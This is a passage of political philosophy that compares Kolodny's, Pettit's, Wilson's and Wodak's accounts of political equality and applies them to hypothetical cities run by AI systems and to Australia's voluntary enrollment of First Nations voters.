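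Ingham uses an extreme example to show that having a choice is not enough. A slave owner dies, and his will lets a slave choose the next owner from a list. The choice may be the most important one the slave ever makes, and it is entirely his, but he and his new master are not equals. The example is also a problem for a simple version of the counterfactual-influence criterion, because the slave's right to choose easily meets it. A defender would have to say that one meaningful right is not enough influence. The slave cannot change anything his master does afterward, so he would fail a test that required a minimum of influence over each vital area of life.

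Bistagnino objects that Kolodny's theory leaves too little room for representatives to change voters' minds, which she considers a valuable part of democracy. This objection applies less to the influence test, because if a representative honestly persuades voters and then does what they now want, their votes still determine what happens.

In other ways, Kolodny's standard is easy to meet. He counts two people's formal influence as equal if their votes would be equally likely to be decisive under the coin-toss assumption that every pattern of other votes is equally likely. According to Pettit's *Domination and Subordination* (2026), Kolodny concedes that this assumption is unrealistic and that a country could meet the standard despite gerrymandering or a permanently outvoted minority. Kolodny also asks for equal informal influence, which would demand much more. But he leaves open whether equal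 influence is necessary if officials meet other conditions, such as using their power only for impersonal reasons.

Kolodny also thinks that people can be inferior only to other people. He considers it a category mistake to rank someone below a collective body such as a state. The state can still put citizens in an inferior position because, "when the robes and badges are stripped away", it consists of other people. But if AI systems that nobody directed made every decision, no people would be ruling the residents, who would all be equals with no influence. Kolodny could use his theory to object to anyone who owned or instructed the systems, but it is hard to see how he could use it to object to the systems themselves.

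Pettit's theory does not have this gap. He objects to domination, which a person suffers when another agent has the power to interfere at will in choices important for living well in her society. The agent can be a collective, and it dominates her even if it never interferes and she never notices its power. An AI system seems to fit his definition of an agent as something that reliably achieves goals in varying circumstances, guided by its representations of those circumstances.

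For Kolodny, subordination has to show in how people behave or feel. The stronger person must use or welcome the power, or the weaker one must submit to it. Pettit illustrates the difference between subordination and domination with Torvald and Nora, the married couple in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*. If Torvald were entirely well disposed toward Nora and regretted the power the law gave him, she would no longer be subordinate, but he would still dominate her.

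Pettit thinks officials could likewise stop subordinating citizens just by holding themselves to Kolodny's conditions. If so, a vote that officials obey only out of decency might meet Kolodny's standard but would not meet Pettit's. Pettit is defending his own theory, and he admits Kolodny's position isn't entirely clear. If Kolodny wants a constitution to enforce the conditions, the two theories would treat most hollow votes alike.

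Pettit argues that strangers who might someday join forces against you do not dominate you now, because they don't yet form a group that can act. By the same reasoning, an enforcer could conclude that residents do not yet have the power to overrule an AI system if they would first have to build an organization from nothing.

### Whether a fair hearing is enough

The political theorist James Lindley Wilson argued in 2019 that citizens should share political authority equally, which requires others to give each citizen's judgments proper consideration. Equal authority doesn't require equal power, so officials may have much more power than anyone else.

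On Wilson's view, participation can be faulty in a way that the influence test misses. Suppose a city picks half of residents' comments at random, without reading any, and then carries them out. The comments have a lot of influence, but nobody has considered what the residents think. Conversely, a resident whose proposal the city weighed carefully and rejected may have no complaint, even though she changed nothing.

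But this view might also accept merely consultative rights. Ingham objects that even if unelected technocrats learned to give everyone's judgments equal consideration, residents would still not be their equals. He thinks they would be equals only if nobody had more arbitrary power than anyone else, meaning power to influence decisions according to personal preference.

A defender of the influence test can add that a hearing is not genuine if no argument could change the decision. The enforcer could check this by rerunning decisions with better or worse arguments, much as the European Court of Human Rights asks whether a strong enough case could succeed. Ingham's technocrats would pass, because good arguments persuade them. They would fail only if the enforcer also required residents' influence not to depend on the technocrats' willingness to listen. Consideration therefore seems a good standard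 for comments and appeals, where someone has to judge the reasons, but it is too weak for votes, which are supposed to bind officials even when they remain unpersuaded.

### Rights that the state discourages people from using

In 1962 Australia let all First Nations people enroll and vote in federal elections. Enrollment was compulsory for other Australians but became compulsory for First Nations people only in 1984, according to the National Museum of Australia. *What Is the Point of Political Equality?* (Wodak 2024) cites historians who found that legislators wanted to avoid international embarrassment but feared a backlash if Aboriginal voters seemed to influence an election. Officials said that nomadic people were hard to enroll, but many First Nations people were not nomadic, and the same difficulties applied to other voters in the outback.

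Wodak uses this history to challenge the common view that political equality means equal opportunity for influence. The exemption let First Nations citizens choose whether to enroll, while other Australians had to. Their votes counted as much as anyone's. By the usual measures they had at least as much opportunity for influence as others, yet the arrangement did not treat them as political equals.

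Wodak concludes that political equality concerns the influence people actually exercise. On this view, the state must treat citizens as equal coauthors of the law. It must not try to make some of them less likely to take part, and it must sometimes encourage those who would otherwise stay away.

A First Nations citizen who enrolled could affect an election as much as anyone else, so an influence test that measures only capacity would detect nothing wrong. That result may be correct about the right itself, but it misses the injustice. A defender of the test could detect the problem by varying what people want instead of how they vote. Suppose 100 members of a group switch their preference from one party to the other. If 95 percent of them vote, the gap between the parties changes by 190 votes. If only 30 percent vote, it changes by 60, so the same shift in opinion has less than a third of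 the effect.

The usual objection to equalizing actual influence is that some people aren't interested in politics. The philosopher Harry Brighouse asks why it should matter if an enthusiast has more influence than someone who would rather "hone his psychic talents". Wodak answers that political equality is about how the state treats people, and that Australia did more than tolerate a lack of interest.

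One could also say that the exemption was wrong simply because it was racist. Wodak replies that if the state chose at random who had to vote, the people it left out would still have a complaint. This reply is less convincing, because a large random group would have about the same mix of opinions as everyone else, so its lower turnout would rarely change a result. Some of its members might also be glad of the exemption. The Australian exemption was worse because it reduced the influence of a particular group with interests of its own, which legislators had reason to want.

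The Australian case therefore gives an enforcer good reason to check whether the state makes some groups less likely to use their rights, though it doesn't establish that everyone must exercise equal influence. A state can have this effect on a group without any law that treats its votes differently. In another of Wodak's examples, the state enrolls some citizens automatically and requires others to tick a box. Ticking the box takes trivial effort, but people tend to stick with the default, so fewer of those who have to tick it would vote. A city whose AI systems reminded only some neighborhoods to comment on its plans could have a similar effect, even if it gave every comment the same weight.
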